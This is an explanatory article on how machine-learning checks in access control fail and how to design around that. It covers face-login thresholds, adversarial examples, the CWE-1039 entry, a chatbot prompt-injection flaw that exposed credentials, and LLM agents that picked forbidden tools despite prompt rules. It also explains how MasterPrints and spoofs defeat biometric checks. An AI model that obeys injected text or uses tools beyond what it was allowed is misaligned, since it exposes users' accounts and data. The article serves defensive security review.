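# Machine-learning checks in access control: how misclassification grants access, and how to design against it

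## Why a classifier's mistake can be a security vulnerability

Access control is the part of a computer system that decides who may enter, what they may do inside and what material may pass through. For most of its history it relied on exact tests, such as whether a password matches or a name is on a list. Many systems now use machine learning for part of this work. A face check unlocks a laptop, an age estimate opens a website, and a filter lets an email into an inbox or a prompt into a chatbot. Each of these is a learned check, meaning a trained model whose output wholly or partly decides whether the system grants access. Engineers fit a trained model to examples instead of writing it out rule by rule, and every such model makes some mistakes. In access control, a mistake can grant access that should have been refused, so an attacker who can cause that mistake can get past the check.

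### From a picture to a permission

Face login on a laptop shows how this happens. The computer holds the camera's picture as a grid of brightness values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. A neural network turns the grid into a much shorter list of numbers, often 128 or 512, none of which stands for a single feature such as a nose or an eyebrow. Engineers train the network on many photographs of many people, adjusting its weights until pictures of the same person produce lists that are close together and pictures of different people produce lists that are far apart. When the owner sets up face login, the laptop stores her list as the enrolment record. At every later login, it computes a new list and measures its distance from the stored one.

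Let f(x) be the list for a picture x and e the enrolment record, both scaled to length 1. The distance between them is d = ‖f(x) − e‖, which runs from 0 for identical lists to 2 for opposite ones. Many systems convert it into a similarity score, s = 1 − d²/2, which rises as the distance falls. The system treats the model's output as a yes when s is above a threshold t.

Suppose the threshold t is 0.70 (all the numbers here are invented). In good light, the owner's image has a distance of 0.60 and scores 0.82, so the laptop unlocks. A colleague's image, at 1.30, scores about 0.16 and is rejected. On a cold morning the owner wears a scarf, which puts her image at 0.85 with a score of 0.64, and she is locked out. Her brother's image, at 0.75, scores 0.72, and the laptop unlocks for him. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would keep the brother out but lock the owner out more often. Lowering it to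 0.60 would let her in with the scarf but also admit more relatives. As long as some other people score higher than the owner does on a bad day, no threshold prevents both errors. Choosing one therefore means deciding which error is worse, and the model cannot make that decision.

In the last step, ordinary code compares the model's output, 0.72, with a threshold of 0.70. Because the output is higher, other code releases a key and opens a session. Later code does not use the score, so a session that began at 0.72 carries the same rights as one that began at 0.99, and every program on the laptop treats the person at the keyboard as the owner, however uncertain the model's estimate was.

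### What a wrong yes costs

Face login is a form of authentication, which establishes who someone is. Wrongly accepting an intruder is serious because the intruder gains all of the real user's access, including to her files, her saved passwords, and her employer's network. The logs will also show her name, which makes the intrusion harder to spot and prove.

Authorization, by contrast, determines what a person may do. The system may already know who the person is, or may not need to know. Learned checks of this kind include a model that estimates a visitor's age before opening an adult website and one that approves a payment because it looks routine. A wrong approval gives someone one permission they should not have. The harm is limited to what that permission allows, which may be trivial or may be a large bank transfer.

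A content filter decides whether an email, file or prompt may pass. False positives and false negatives are easy to confuse here. Engineers usually build a filter to detect bad material, so the error that lets a malicious message through is a false negative. This error doesn't itself give anyone an account or a right, and its effect depends on who or what receives the message. A phishing email that reaches a careful reader may do nothing, while a hostile prompt that reaches a language model with access to customer records may do a lot of harm.

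### How this differs from a password

When someone types a password, the system runs it through a fixed calculation and compares the result with a stored value. A check on a digital signature, the cryptographic proof that a file comes from a particular sender, works similarly. One wrong character or altered bit leads to a refusal, so a nearly correct password is no more use to a stranger than a wild guess. These mechanisms also fail, often and badly, but usually because people choose weak passwords, fall for phishing or leave keys in public folders. The comparison itself still gives the correct result for its input.

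A machine-learning check can make mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool it. A face matcher, for example, estimates how likely two faces are to match. It will normally give the same picture the same score each time, but some scores are wrong. The inputs are also often public. A password is useful because others don't know it, but people's faces are on social media and their voices are on voicemail greetings, and they can't change either after a leak. Spam filters have a similar problem because the attacker writes the input.

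A classifier's score can also rise gradually. One change to a picture can raise it from 0.50 to 0.55, and a further change can raise it again. An attacker who can see the score, or who has a similar model to practise on, can therefore improve the picture step by step. Password guessing doesn't allow this, because a nearly correct guess is rejected like any other wrong one.

In 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues published a method for altering malicious PDF files, using the detector's own mathematics, until the detector rated them harmless. At the end of that year, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes too slight for a person to notice could make image classifiers mislabel pictures. The same altered pictures often fooled other networks that the team had trained separately. The team called them adversarial examples, a term for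 inputs altered on purpose so that a model misclassifies them.

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation in 2014. If a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, an attacker who shifts every input by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score will raise it by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights. The picture above has 150,528 values. With an average weight size of 0.001 and a shift of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, each value adds an average of 0.00001 to the score. Together they add about 1.5, which can be more than enough to cross a threshold. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but the researchers argued that they behave enough like one for the same effect to occur. The attacker still has to get those exact pixels to the model, which is hard to do through a real camera pointed at a real scene because the camera blurs fine adjustments.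 It is much easier with emails, files and prompts, which arrive as the attacker wrote them.

### MITRE's name for the weakness

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, lists the kinds of mistake that lead to security flaws in products. One entry, *CWE-1039*, "Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism", covers products that use machine learning or a similar technique to recognise complex inputs such as images or audio, but do not properly detect or handle inputs that someone has modified or constructed to make the product recognise the wrong thing. Where security decisions depend on the result, MITRE writes, "any mistake in classification can introduce a vulnerability".

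MITRE lists bypassing a protection mechanism as one consequence, since an attacker may craft inputs that are "misinterpreted in a way that grants excess privileges". The attacker would be doing deliberately what the brother at the laptop did by accident. The entry also covers service disruption and leaks of training data. MITRE classifies it under both "Protection Mechanism Failure" and "Incorrect Comparison", and the face login is a fair example of each. MITRE seems unsure of this placement, since it notes in the entry that the weakness may belong with type conversion errors instead.

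MITRE's explanation of the causes is weaker. It lists inadequate training data, insufficient testing and a lack of outside validation of the inputs, which suggests that a diligent team could avoid the weakness altogether. But Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples in networks that performed well on ordinary test pictures. Elsewhere in the entry, MITRE calls the weakness a result of "choices made during optimization", which is closer to what the research found. Most of the remedies it lists are ways to harden the model. A separate entry, CWE-654, covers reliance on a single factor in a security decision.

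MITRE added CWE-1039 in March 2018 and changed little in it until 3 April 2025, when it revised the title, description, consequences and mitigations. MITRE's *News & Events* (2025) counted these changes among the "major updates" of that release. The old title began with "Automated Recognition Mechanism" and the new one begins with "Inadequate Detection or Handling", which moves the emphasis from the presence of a model to the failure to deal with hostile inputs. MITRE updated the entry's real-world examples on 30 April 2026, and it now lists one, a biometric login that attackers could bypass with inputs altered to make the model accept them. GCVE's *CWE-1039*, a copy of the entry in a European vulnerability database, identifies this as CVE-2025-26644, a flaw in Microsoft's Windows Hello. Anyone who cites the entry formally should check its current wording, because MITRE's *News & Events*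 (2026) announced major changes to 1,179 entries with version 5.0 of the catalogue on 28 October 2026.

### Three vulnerabilities, and perhaps one model error

Very few published vulnerabilities carry the CWE-1039 label. GCVE lists six, but three are GitHub's duplicates of the other three. Another public index, cve.yack.one's *CWE-1039*, listed three in mid-2026. Those three concern Windows Hello, a chatbot called Aidex and Cisco's network security products.

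The best-fitting case is a flaw in Windows Hello, the sign-in system for Microsoft Windows. In its record of 8 April 2025, which GCVE reproduces, Microsoft attributes the flaw to inadequate handling of adversarial inputs, which let an unauthorised attacker at the machine impersonate someone else. Microsoft rated its severity 5.1 out of 10. The attack was hard to carry out and needed physical or other local access, but it required no existing account and no help from the victim. The record doesn't describe the method, so the public evidence that a model erred is limited to MITRE's summary of the case and Microsoft's choice of this category for the flaw when it could have used a vaguer one.

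AiDex, a chatbot built on a large language model, is harder to categorize. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in AiDex* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes two critical flaws that the researcher David Utón discovered in it. The flaw labelled CWE-1039 let a logged-in user misuse the chat to list other people's credentials and to create or modify accounts. This was probably prompt injection, in which a language model follows text in its input as an instruction. Tenable's *CVE-2025-3579* (2025) uses that term for the other flaw, which let users run commands on the server through the same chat field. INCIBE classified that flaw as CWE-94 (code injection).

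The Aidex vulnerability involved misclassification only in a loose sense, because no model was judging whether the user had a right to see the credentials. The language model took the user's text as a request to act on, and the application evidently could read credentials and edit accounts for anyone who asked. A fixed rule, meaning an ordinary program condition with no trained model, could have refused that request however persuasive the text was. The CWE-1039 label is defensible because MITRE mentions manipulated chatbots in that entry, but the more serious mistake was the lack of an authorization check between the chatbot and the accounts. The severity score of 9.3 reflects what the chatbot could reach. It comes from a newer version of the scoring system than Microsoft's score of 5.1, so the two are not exactly comparable.

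The Cisco case appears to be misfiled under CWE-1039. Snort is an engine that inspects network traffic for signs of attack. Cisco (2023) traced the flaw to Snort's module for FTP, an old protocol for transferring files. An attacker could use specially crafted FTP traffic to bypass inspection and deliver a malicious payload. Cisco's advisory doesn't mention machine learning, and the description fits an ordinary bug in the code that interprets the protocol. The harm resembles that of a fooled content filter, which may be why someone at Cisco chose CWE-1039. But a patch can remove a bug of this sort, whereas nobody can promise to remove a model's tendency to misread some inputs.

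On this reading, CWE-1039 has been applied to three published vulnerabilities in eight years. In one, a model's mistake very likely granted access. In another, the flaw was a missing authorization check, reached through a language model. The third involved no visible model.

### Why the count is so low

The low count under CWE-1039 does not show that attackers rarely fool learned checks, largely because of how vulnerabilities get their labels. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) gives a better idea of the scale. It used a system of cooperating AI agents to sort about 128,000 vulnerabilities published between 2021 and 2025. About 0.52% of them, or roughly 670, fell under adversarial AI, compared with three under CWE-1039. The 670 are not all fooled classifiers, because the category follows a broad taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST that also includes attacks on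 training data and privacy. Some may also be sorting errors. If the agents wrongly flagged just one unrelated record in a thousand, those errors would make up nearly a fifth of the total. Even after a generous discount for both problems, the gap is too wide to be explained by a shortage of attacks on AI.

Some of the missing cases appear under other labels. MITRE has an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, and CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists 32 vulnerabilities under it, though some may be duplicates. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-4399* (2026) describes a prompt-injection flaw in a chatbot called Millie, and NIST's *CVE-2026-4399* (2026) classifies it as CWE-77, command injection. This flaw and the two Aidex flaws all involve chatbots, but each is under a different heading. In *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, a grouping of four entries from April 2026, MITRE acknowledges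 that it is "still difficult to distinguish" AI attacks from the underlying weaknesses, and adds that many public reports about AI stem from common software flaws. MITRE also asks for careful review before anyone applies the CWE-1039 label.

Other failures never get a CVE number. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions, from its CVE policy, and it generally does not reserve numbers for problems on its own servers. This is one company's policy, but the reasoning behind the server rule is common. CVE numbers exist largely so that customers know to install a fix, and customers have nothing to install when the supplier repairs its own servers. Age checks, email filters and prompt filters often run on a supplier's servers. Windows Hello, the clearest case in the catalogue, runs on the customer's computer, which is probably part of the reason it is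 listed.

People also disagree about whether a fooled model counts as a vulnerability at all. In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA argues that it generally does not. In its view, a model that mislabels a doctored stop sign is applying its parameters as trained, and every model of its type is susceptible to the same error, so a CVE number would not identify anything specific to fix. NVIDIA instead faults applications that expose a model without controlling access or catching hostile inputs. It makes a possible exception for models deliberately sabotaged during training. An AI working group that reports to the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, likewise attributed most problems to the applications of models rather than to the models.

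For a designer, this argument is mostly right and useful. It puts responsibility on the people who decided that a score above 0.70 should unlock a laptop, and who could have granted less access. It also fits the Windows Hello record, where Microsoft assigned the CVE number to versions of Windows, not to the model's weights. The argument is less reassuring for buyers. If all such models are susceptible to adversarial inputs, and the catalogue deliberately leaves out shared properties, then the lack of an entry is almost no evidence about whether a given face check can be fooled. A reviewer who finds no entry for a product under CWE-1039 still has to measure its errors and test it against deliberate deception.

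## Listing the learned checks in a system and what each one grants

The first step of a review is to trace every learned check in the system from its input to the permission it grants. A reviewer can only test the checks she knows about. She also needs to know what each one grants because, as MITRE notes in CWE-1039, the consequences of fooling a model depend on how the application uses it.

Starting from the permission is usually easiest. For each thing worth protecting, such as a door, a payment or a folder of customer records, the reviewer finds the code that grants access and reads backwards through its conditions. If a condition compares a score with a number, or checks for a label such as "low risk", a model may have produced that value. Some suppliers return only a yes or no, so she also has to ask them how their service produces that answer. She then traces data forward from cameras,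 inboxes and text boxes to wherever it ends up. This catches filters, which often let material through without any step that looks like granting access.

### Six questions for each check

1. Who controls the input? A stranger writes every word of the email he sends, but has less control over what a camera in a lobby records. If the model reads database fields, the answer is whoever can edit those fields.
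2. What does a yes unlock? This includes everything that later code allows without a further check, such as the saved passwords on an unlocked laptop.
3. For how long? A door may open for eight seconds, while a login can stay valid for weeks.
4. Can anyone undo it? An administrator can end a session but can't take back a copied file.
5. What happens if the model times out or crashes? Some systems let everything through so that work can continue. Others refuse everyone, or offer a fallback route, meaning another way in, such as a PIN. MITRE recommends handing over to a person or to backup software when the model's confidence is abnormally high or low. Any such route needs its own entry in the inventory.
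6. What else must be true before the system gives access? Only conditions that the model cannot override count here. An instruction in a language model's prompt is not one of them. In *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026), a model whose prompt listed the tools it could use still chose forbidden ones in 37% of 200 tasks, and the figure fell to zero when a separate program removed those tools from its view.

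### A worked example

A hypothetical accounting firm has four learned checks: a face-recognition door, face login on laptops, an email filter and an AI assistant that reads incoming mail. The assistant uses a language model to determine which requests in a message to carry out. It works through one shared account that can open every client's records.

| Question | Office door | Laptop login | Email filter | AI assistant |
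|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the input? | Anyone at the camera | Anyone holding the laptop | Anyone who can send an email | Anyone whose email passes the filter |
| What does a yes unlock? | The office floor | One employee's files and passwords | Delivery to the inbox and the assistant | All client records, and sending mail from the firm |
| For how long? | Eight seconds, but a visitor can stay all day | Up to ten hours | Until someone deletes the message | One task per request |
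| Can anyone undo it? | Staff can remove a visitor | IT can end the session, but not recover copied files | IT can delete the message, but not reverse what the assistant did | Not once an email has left the firm |
| What happens if the model fails? | The door stays locked and reception has a key | The laptop asks for a PIN | Mail passes unfiltered after 30 seconds | Mail waits |
| What else must be true? | Nothing | The person must have the laptop | The sender's domain must have a valid signature | The filter must have passed the email |

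The door's face check is the only control on access to the office floor, so a single false match lets a stranger in. Unlocking a laptop also requires having the laptop, but this adds less protection than it seems to because staff leave laptops on their desks. Anyone the door wrongly admits can pick one up and present the same face to the laptop's check.

The email filter guards more than the door or laptop check does, although it looks like the least important of the four. The firm bought it to stop spam, before it had the assistant. Now a message that passes the filter reaches a program that can open every client's records, and the filter lets everything through when it is slow. The signature condition helps little, because an attacker can register a domain and sign his own mail. The only other obstacle is the assistant's judgement about which requests to follow, which comes from a second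 model reading the same text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests a good question for both mail columns: "what authority can untrusted content cause to be exercised"?

### How a model becomes the only control by accident

A small change to the procedure around a model can make it the only control, even if the model itself stays the same. Suppose a firm uses a model to give every request for a shared folder a risk score, and a manager reads the score before deciding. The model rates 2% of improper requests as low risk, and the manager wrongly approves one in ten of those, so 0.2% of improper requests get through this way. Then requests pile up, and someone adds a rule that automatically approves every request rated low risk. Now 2% get through, ten times as many. The firm also loses the manager's corrections, which might have revealed the problem. The design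 document may still describe the score as advice, so the reviewer needs to check the running configuration.

Limiting automatic approval to a model's confident answers makes it safer only if the model is more confident in clear cases than in doubtful ones. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, studied language models that answer phone apps' requests for data such as location or contacts. They proposed enforcing confident answers automatically and leaving uncertain ones to the user. GPT-4o's confidence tended to be higher when more people had made the same choice (a correlation of 0.51), but GPT-4.1's showed effectively no such relationship (−0.02). A team that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 could keep its confidence threshold without noticing that the threshold no longer separated clear cases from doubtful ones.

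Sometimes the second check exists but nobody turns it on. *Adversarial Learning* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2017) mentions a child who was able to order something through an Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, because the parents had not set up the password. The speech recogniser may have made no mistake, but no other step checked whether the person speaking had permission to buy anything.

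### Models that replace the written policy

In most of these examples, a model makes one judgement, such as whose face is at the camera, and written rules determine what happens next. Some researchers want models to replace the rules as well. The survey *Machine Learning in Access Control* (Nobi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes models that help administrators write or check a policy from models that decide requests themselves. A model that decides requests may control every permission in an organisation, so it belongs at the top of the inventory.

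The argument for such models is that people can't keep up with large policies. Administrators have to define roles or attributes for thousands of employees and files, write rules that combine them, and update everything when someone changes jobs. In practice, some people keep access they shouldn't have, and others lack access they need. In *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control*, Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed training a neural network on an organisation's existing permissions instead. Each training example contains facts about a user and a resource, often eight of each, followed by a 1 or 0 for each operation, such as reading or writing. The facts can be raw records, such as the date someone joined, so nobody has to categorise them first. For a new request, the network gives a probability for each operation, and the system grants those above 0.5.

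The team tested this on two datasets from Amazon and eight synthetic ones. On most of them, the network granted fewer than 5% of the requests it should have refused, and on the balanced datasets it granted more than 95% of the legitimate ones. Two programs that extract readable rules from the same data rarely granted access wrongly, but one allowed only 20–85% of legitimate requests and the other at most 25%. These results are good evidence that a network handles messy records better, but weaker evidence that readable rules are inadequate, because the team generated the synthetic permissions from written rules and, in several datasets, withheld some of the relevant facts from every method.

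An error rate just under 5% is also high for a whole access policy. In a company with 200,000 forbidden combinations of employee and file, it could leave almost 10,000 open. The training data consists of past grants, including the excess permissions the proposal is meant to fix. In one Amazon dataset, about 93% of the examples were grants, and the network also tended to grant access.

### Changing or hiding an attribute

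An attacker who wants access from such a network has to alter the facts it uses to decide. Nobi and colleagues tested this on 4,581 refused requests. They ranked the facts by their influence on the network's decisions, then replaced them one at a time with values from a request the network had granted. Changing one fact turned about 5% of the refusals into grants, and changing two turned about a third. Further changes raised the share above half, but by the sixth it had fallen below 40%, perhaps because the altered records no longer resembled anything in the training data.

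Some of those grants may have been correct. If a clerk's record changes to match a manager's, a written policy might also give her the manager's access, and the team did not report how often the original rules would have agreed with the network. The experiment still shows how important it is to control who can edit the influential facts. An administrator can see which fields matter in a written rule and restrict changes to them, but she has to estimate which ones matter to a network. Even a harmless-looking field that employees fill in themselves could affect its decisions.

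Hiding a fact may also work. A written rule that requires a certain department denies access when the department is blank, but a rule that refuses contractors can grant it if someone deletes the word "contractor". A network has to treat the blank as some kind of input, and nobody can tell from its weights whether it will grant access. The 2022 team left this attack for later research. In *Toward secure and practical machine learning-based access control*, Balogun, GhasemiGol and colleagues (2026) attacked five types of deep-learning model without using knowledge of their internals. They found weaknesses across all five types, so keeping the model secret offers little protection.

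### Whether anyone can read the rule

The main objection to these networks is that nobody can read the policy they apply. Nobi and colleagues tried scoring each fact's influence and training a decision tree, a chain of simple yes-or-no tests, to imitate the network. Both methods help, but the tree is an approximation, so an auditor who approves it has not approved the policy in force. Changing the policy is also awkward, because an administrator must retrain the network or adjust it with new examples, and the adjustment can disrupt what it learned before. The team suggested using the network alongside conventional access control or for background auditing, and did not advocate immediate replacement. *Machine Learning in Access Control* (2025), an updated survey, still lists opaque decisions and difficult administration among the field's limitations.

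Written policies can be hard to understand too. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) examined rules of the form "only X may do Y" in five public policies. One of the researchers turned such sentences into 23 rules refusing everyone else, and 16 of them blocked requests that the policy allowed. For example, one section might state that only project leaders may edit budgets, while another lets accountants edit all of them. Language models made the same mistake at similar rates. People also struggle to spot errors in finished policies. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), a tool that summarised what a policy actually allows helped 41 practitioners find faults, raising detection by over 50 percentage points on the hardest task.

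But mistakes in written rules are easier to find and fix. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati checked every possible request, up to 794,250 per policy, and traced each wrong refusal to the conflicting rules. Someone could run the same requests through a neural network, but without a written policy there would be no agreed answers to compare with its output. This seems to me a strong reason to keep the written policy even where a network handles some requests.

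### Language models that decide requests

Language models can apply a policy written in plain English and give reasons for each decision. *LLMAC* (2026) used one model in place of rules based on roles, attributes and ownership, and reported 98.5% accuracy with written explanations. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) has the model decide permission as part of its reasoning, before it answers. Written reasons are easier to read than a network's weights, but the model generates them as text, and they may not describe what produced the decision.

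The best argument for these systems is that the people they would replace are often careless. Groschupp and colleagues collected 14,682 decisions from 307 phone users. When an app asked for access it clearly did not need, users refused only 55% of the time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six such requests, but Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 allowed three of them, sometimes because the app's justification sounded plausible. The study assumed that no app would try to deceive the model, which is a large assumption because the app's developer writes the description the model reads.

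Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, let language-model agents grant and revoke access on a simulated military network. Separate agents examined identity, certificates, threats and other evidence. The system decided 95% of 160 synthetic requests correctly, wrongly granting three and wrongly refusing five. An ordinary program that encoded the same policies as fixed rules made no mistakes and answered in under a millisecond, while the agents took 45 to 134 seconds on a machine without a graphics processor.

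Roy and colleagues argue that agents can adapt to threats for which nobody has written a rule. Their test could not show this, because the fixed rules already covered every request in it. They also count the removal of manual steps as a benefit, but the same change made the folder-risk model a sole control. They argue that one compromised agent could block access but never grant it alone. However, all the agents run on the same Llama 3.1 model, and each puts request details and stored policy text into its prompt, so one hostile passage might mislead several of them at once. Anyone who can edit the stored policies can also influence the decisions. The researchers did not test prompt injection.

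## Measuring how often a check wrongly says yes

Once a reviewer knows what each check grants, she needs to know how often it accepts the wrong person. Suppliers publish error rates per try, but the chance of a break-in also depends on how many tries an attacker gets and how many records the system compares him with. That chance changes completely if he presents a fake.

Face, voice and fingerprint checks have three main error rates. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts when nobody is trying to deceive it. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between a person and their own record that it wrongly rejects. The spoof acceptance rate (SAR) is the share of deliberate fakes, such as photos or masks, that it accepts. The SAR appears in standards as IAPAR, or as IAPMR in older documents.

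Some suppliers quote a false acceptance rate (FAR) instead of an FMR. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes passwordless login, defines FAR per login transaction in its test rules, *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). A transaction may include several attempts, so a system that allows three can have a FAR up to three times its FMR.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. In an invented example, a face login has an FMR of 1 in 1,000 and an FNMR of 1% at a threshold of 0.60. At 0.70 the rates are 1 in 10,000 and 3%, and at 0.75 they are 1 in 50,000 and 8%. If a firm's staff log in 1,000 times a day, the check wrongly refuses them 10 times a day at 0.60, 30 times at 0.70 and 80 times at 0.75. After each refusal, the employee has to try again or use the fallback route.

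A supplier can reach almost any FMR by raising the threshold, so the figure means little without the FNMR at the same setting. The FIDO Alliance requires laboratories to use the same threshold for both measurements and for the spoof tests. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), written for US government systems, require an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommend an FNMR below 5%. The FMR limit applies to every demographic group separately, including groups by sex and skin tone where these affect accuracy. An average could hide a group with a worse rate. If the FMR is 1 in 20,000 for 90% of users and 1 in 1,800 for the rest, the average is still about 1 in 10,000.

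### From one try to many

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, the chance over 100 tries is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. The table applies the same formula to other rates.

| Chance per try | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (FMR of 1 in 10,000) | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
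| 1% (SAR) | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 7% (SAR) | 7% | 30% | 52% | 99.9% |
| 15% (SAR) | 15% | 56% | 80% | over 99.9% |

Independence is a fair assumption when 100 different strangers each try once. It is a much weaker assumption when one stranger tries 100 times, because a face that looks nothing like the owner's on the first try will probably look nothing like it on the fiftieth. His chance of being accepted at least once is between 0.01% and 1%. Multiplying the false-accept rate by the number of tries gives an upper limit on that chance, whether or not the tries are independent.

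Temoshok and colleagues also limit the number of tries. After five failures in a row, or ten with liveness detection that meets their requirements, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each further try. After 50 failures, or 100 with liveness detection, it must turn off the biometric check. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, a stranger who gets 100 tries has only about a 1% chance of being accepted.

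The same cap offers much less protection against fakes. The guidelines recommend a SAR below 7%. At 7%, an attacker with 100 independent tries would almost certainly get in, and the waiting would take only 45 minutes. NIST reduces this risk by accepting biometrics only together with a physical device, and agencies may set lower caps. A firm that relies on the face check alone has good reason to allow only five tries, which still gives the attacker a 30% chance of getting in if the tries are independent.

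### Searching a gallery

People do not identify themselves at the accounting firm's office door, so the system compares each face with every enrolled employee's. With 1,000 records and an FMR of 1 in 10,000, a stranger's chance of matching somebody is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. In *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security*, Durbet and Lafourcade (2024) show that the median number of tries before a success is about 0.69 divided by the product of the FMR and the number of records. Here that is about seven, so if seven strangers try the door, the odds are about even that it opens for at least one of them.

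This calculation assumes that matching one employee does not change the chance of matching another. In practice, a stranger who matches one employee may also match her sister, so fewer strangers account for the false matches. Without independence, the chance that a stranger matches at least one employee could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%. Durbet and Lafourcade recommend assuming independence for a cautious estimate, which is sensible for planning.

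They conclude that current systems, even with small databases, are not accurate enough to resist an attacker who will accept a match with any record. That conclusion is harsh because they allow the attacker unlimited tries and apply a standard from cryptography, where an attack should take about 2¹²⁸ guesses. A door with a receptionist beside it doesn't need that much protection. Their formula is still useful for setting the threshold. The FMR has to be about 1 in 10 million to keep a stranger's chance of matching any of 1,000 records at 1 in 10,000. The best face systems in NIST's evaluations have reached 1 in 100 million, so this is achievable, though the system will refuse more employees at the stricter threshold.

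Employees can also match each other. A group of 1,000 people contains 499,500 pairs, and at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 about 50 of those pairs would match. With only 119 people, the chance of at least one such pair is about 50%. At the office door, mistaking one employee for another just puts the wrong name in the log, but at a restricted room it could let in someone without clearance.

A phone with several enrolled fingers is a very small gallery. The FIDO Alliance uses the same formula to decide how many fingers a product may enrol. If one finger has a false accept rate of 1 in 50,000, a phone can hold five fingers, which brings it to the limit of 1 in 10,000.

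### Several tries with one fake

At a spoof acceptance rate (SAR) of 7%, an attacker's chance of getting in within ten tries depends on how the tries are related. If 7% of fakes work every time and the rest never do, the chance stays at 7%. If the tries are independent, it is about 52%. It could be as high as 70% if the attacker learns from each failure and never repeats a mistake.

The first assumption suits an attacker who holds up the same photo in the same position and light. His tries become closer to independent as he varies the angle and lighting or switches to a new fake. Independence also fits a thief who has ten stolen phones and one fake for each owner. He has about a 52% chance of opening at least one phone.

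The raw results can show which assumption is closer. Suppose a laboratory attacks ten people's phones ten times each and succeeds seven times in total. The SAR is 7% whether all seven successes were on one person's phone or each was on a different person's. But ten tries per phone opened one phone in ten in the first case and seven in ten in the second, so a buyer should ask for the results per person.

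### A mail filter's miss rate

For a content filter, the equivalent of a wrong acceptance is a miss, a malicious message that gets through. Suppose the accounting firm receives 8,000 emails a day, 400 of them malicious, and its filter misses 0.5% of the malicious ones (these numbers are also invented). On average, two malicious emails get through each day. If the misses are independent, about 13% of days pass without one.

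The firm's filter also lets mail through unchecked when it takes more than 30 seconds. If that happens to 1% of messages, the true miss rate is about 1.5%, and six malicious messages get through each day instead of two. A supplier's test is unlikely to include messages that timed out, because the model never judged them.

An email filter's errors are often not independent, because attackers send the same message many times and the filter gives identical text the same score. The firm might see no misses for 200 days and then 400 in one morning. The average is still two a day, but the damage could be very different from that of two misses every day.

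A reviewer should also check which denominator the supplier used to calculate its error rate. Suppose 400 of 8,000 messages are malicious, and a filter classifies 99.5% of the 8,000 correctly. It makes 40 errors, and if all 40 are malicious messages that it let through, it has missed 10% of the attacks.

### Why strangers are a poor guide to attackers

FMR measures how often a check wrongly matches people who present their own faces or fingers without trying to pass as someone else. Temoshok and colleagues say that it cannot give enough confidence by itself because it "does not account for active impersonation attacks". They add that biometric features are not secrets. Mohan (2018) similarly writes in *Better Biometrics in Android P* that the two rates phone makers used to report measure accuracy on random samples, so neither is much use for predicting how well a phone will withstand an attack.

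In the threshold example, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 cut false matches between strangers to a fifth, but it would do little against a good photo of the owner, which scores about as well as the owner does. Liveness detection is meant to stop such photos, and FMR does not measure how well it does so.

Google's test protocol for Android phones, *Measure biometric unlock security*, allows an FAR of 1 in 50,000 and an SAR of 7% in its highest class. At those limits, a fake is 3,500 times as likely to succeed as a random stranger.

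FMR can also understate the risk from people who are not using a fake. The FIDO Alliance advises laboratories not to include identical twins among their test subjects. That is reasonable for estimating an average, but the result does not reflect the risk to someone whose twin tries to unlock her phone. FMR is still the right figure for the risk that a stranger could unlock a lost phone.

### Prints and faces that match many people

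An attacker who has no copy of the victim's face or finger can still be accepted more often than the FMR indicates if he finds an input that resembles many people. In 2017 Aditi Roy, Nasir Memon and Arun Ross described such fingerprints, which they called MasterPrints. The weakness arises because a phone's small sensor captures only part of a finger, so the phone stores many partial prints and accepts a match with any of them. According to *A Novel Approach for Partial Fingerprint Identification to Mitigate MasterPrint Generation* (2019), the five best MasterPrints together matched 26% of the people in one dataset and 65% in another.

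In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to produce fingerprint images, then searched for the image that matched the most people. They tested it on 360 people whose prints were not used in the search, with 12 partial prints for each. At an FMR of 0.1%, an ordinary print would have about a 1.2% chance of matching at least one of a person's 12 prints, but the best synthetic print matched 22.5% of the people. At the stricter FMR of 0.01%, another synthetic print matched 1.1%, or four people. A print from the same project also matched about 3% to 4% of people, at an FMR of 0.1%, on two matching programs that the search had not used.

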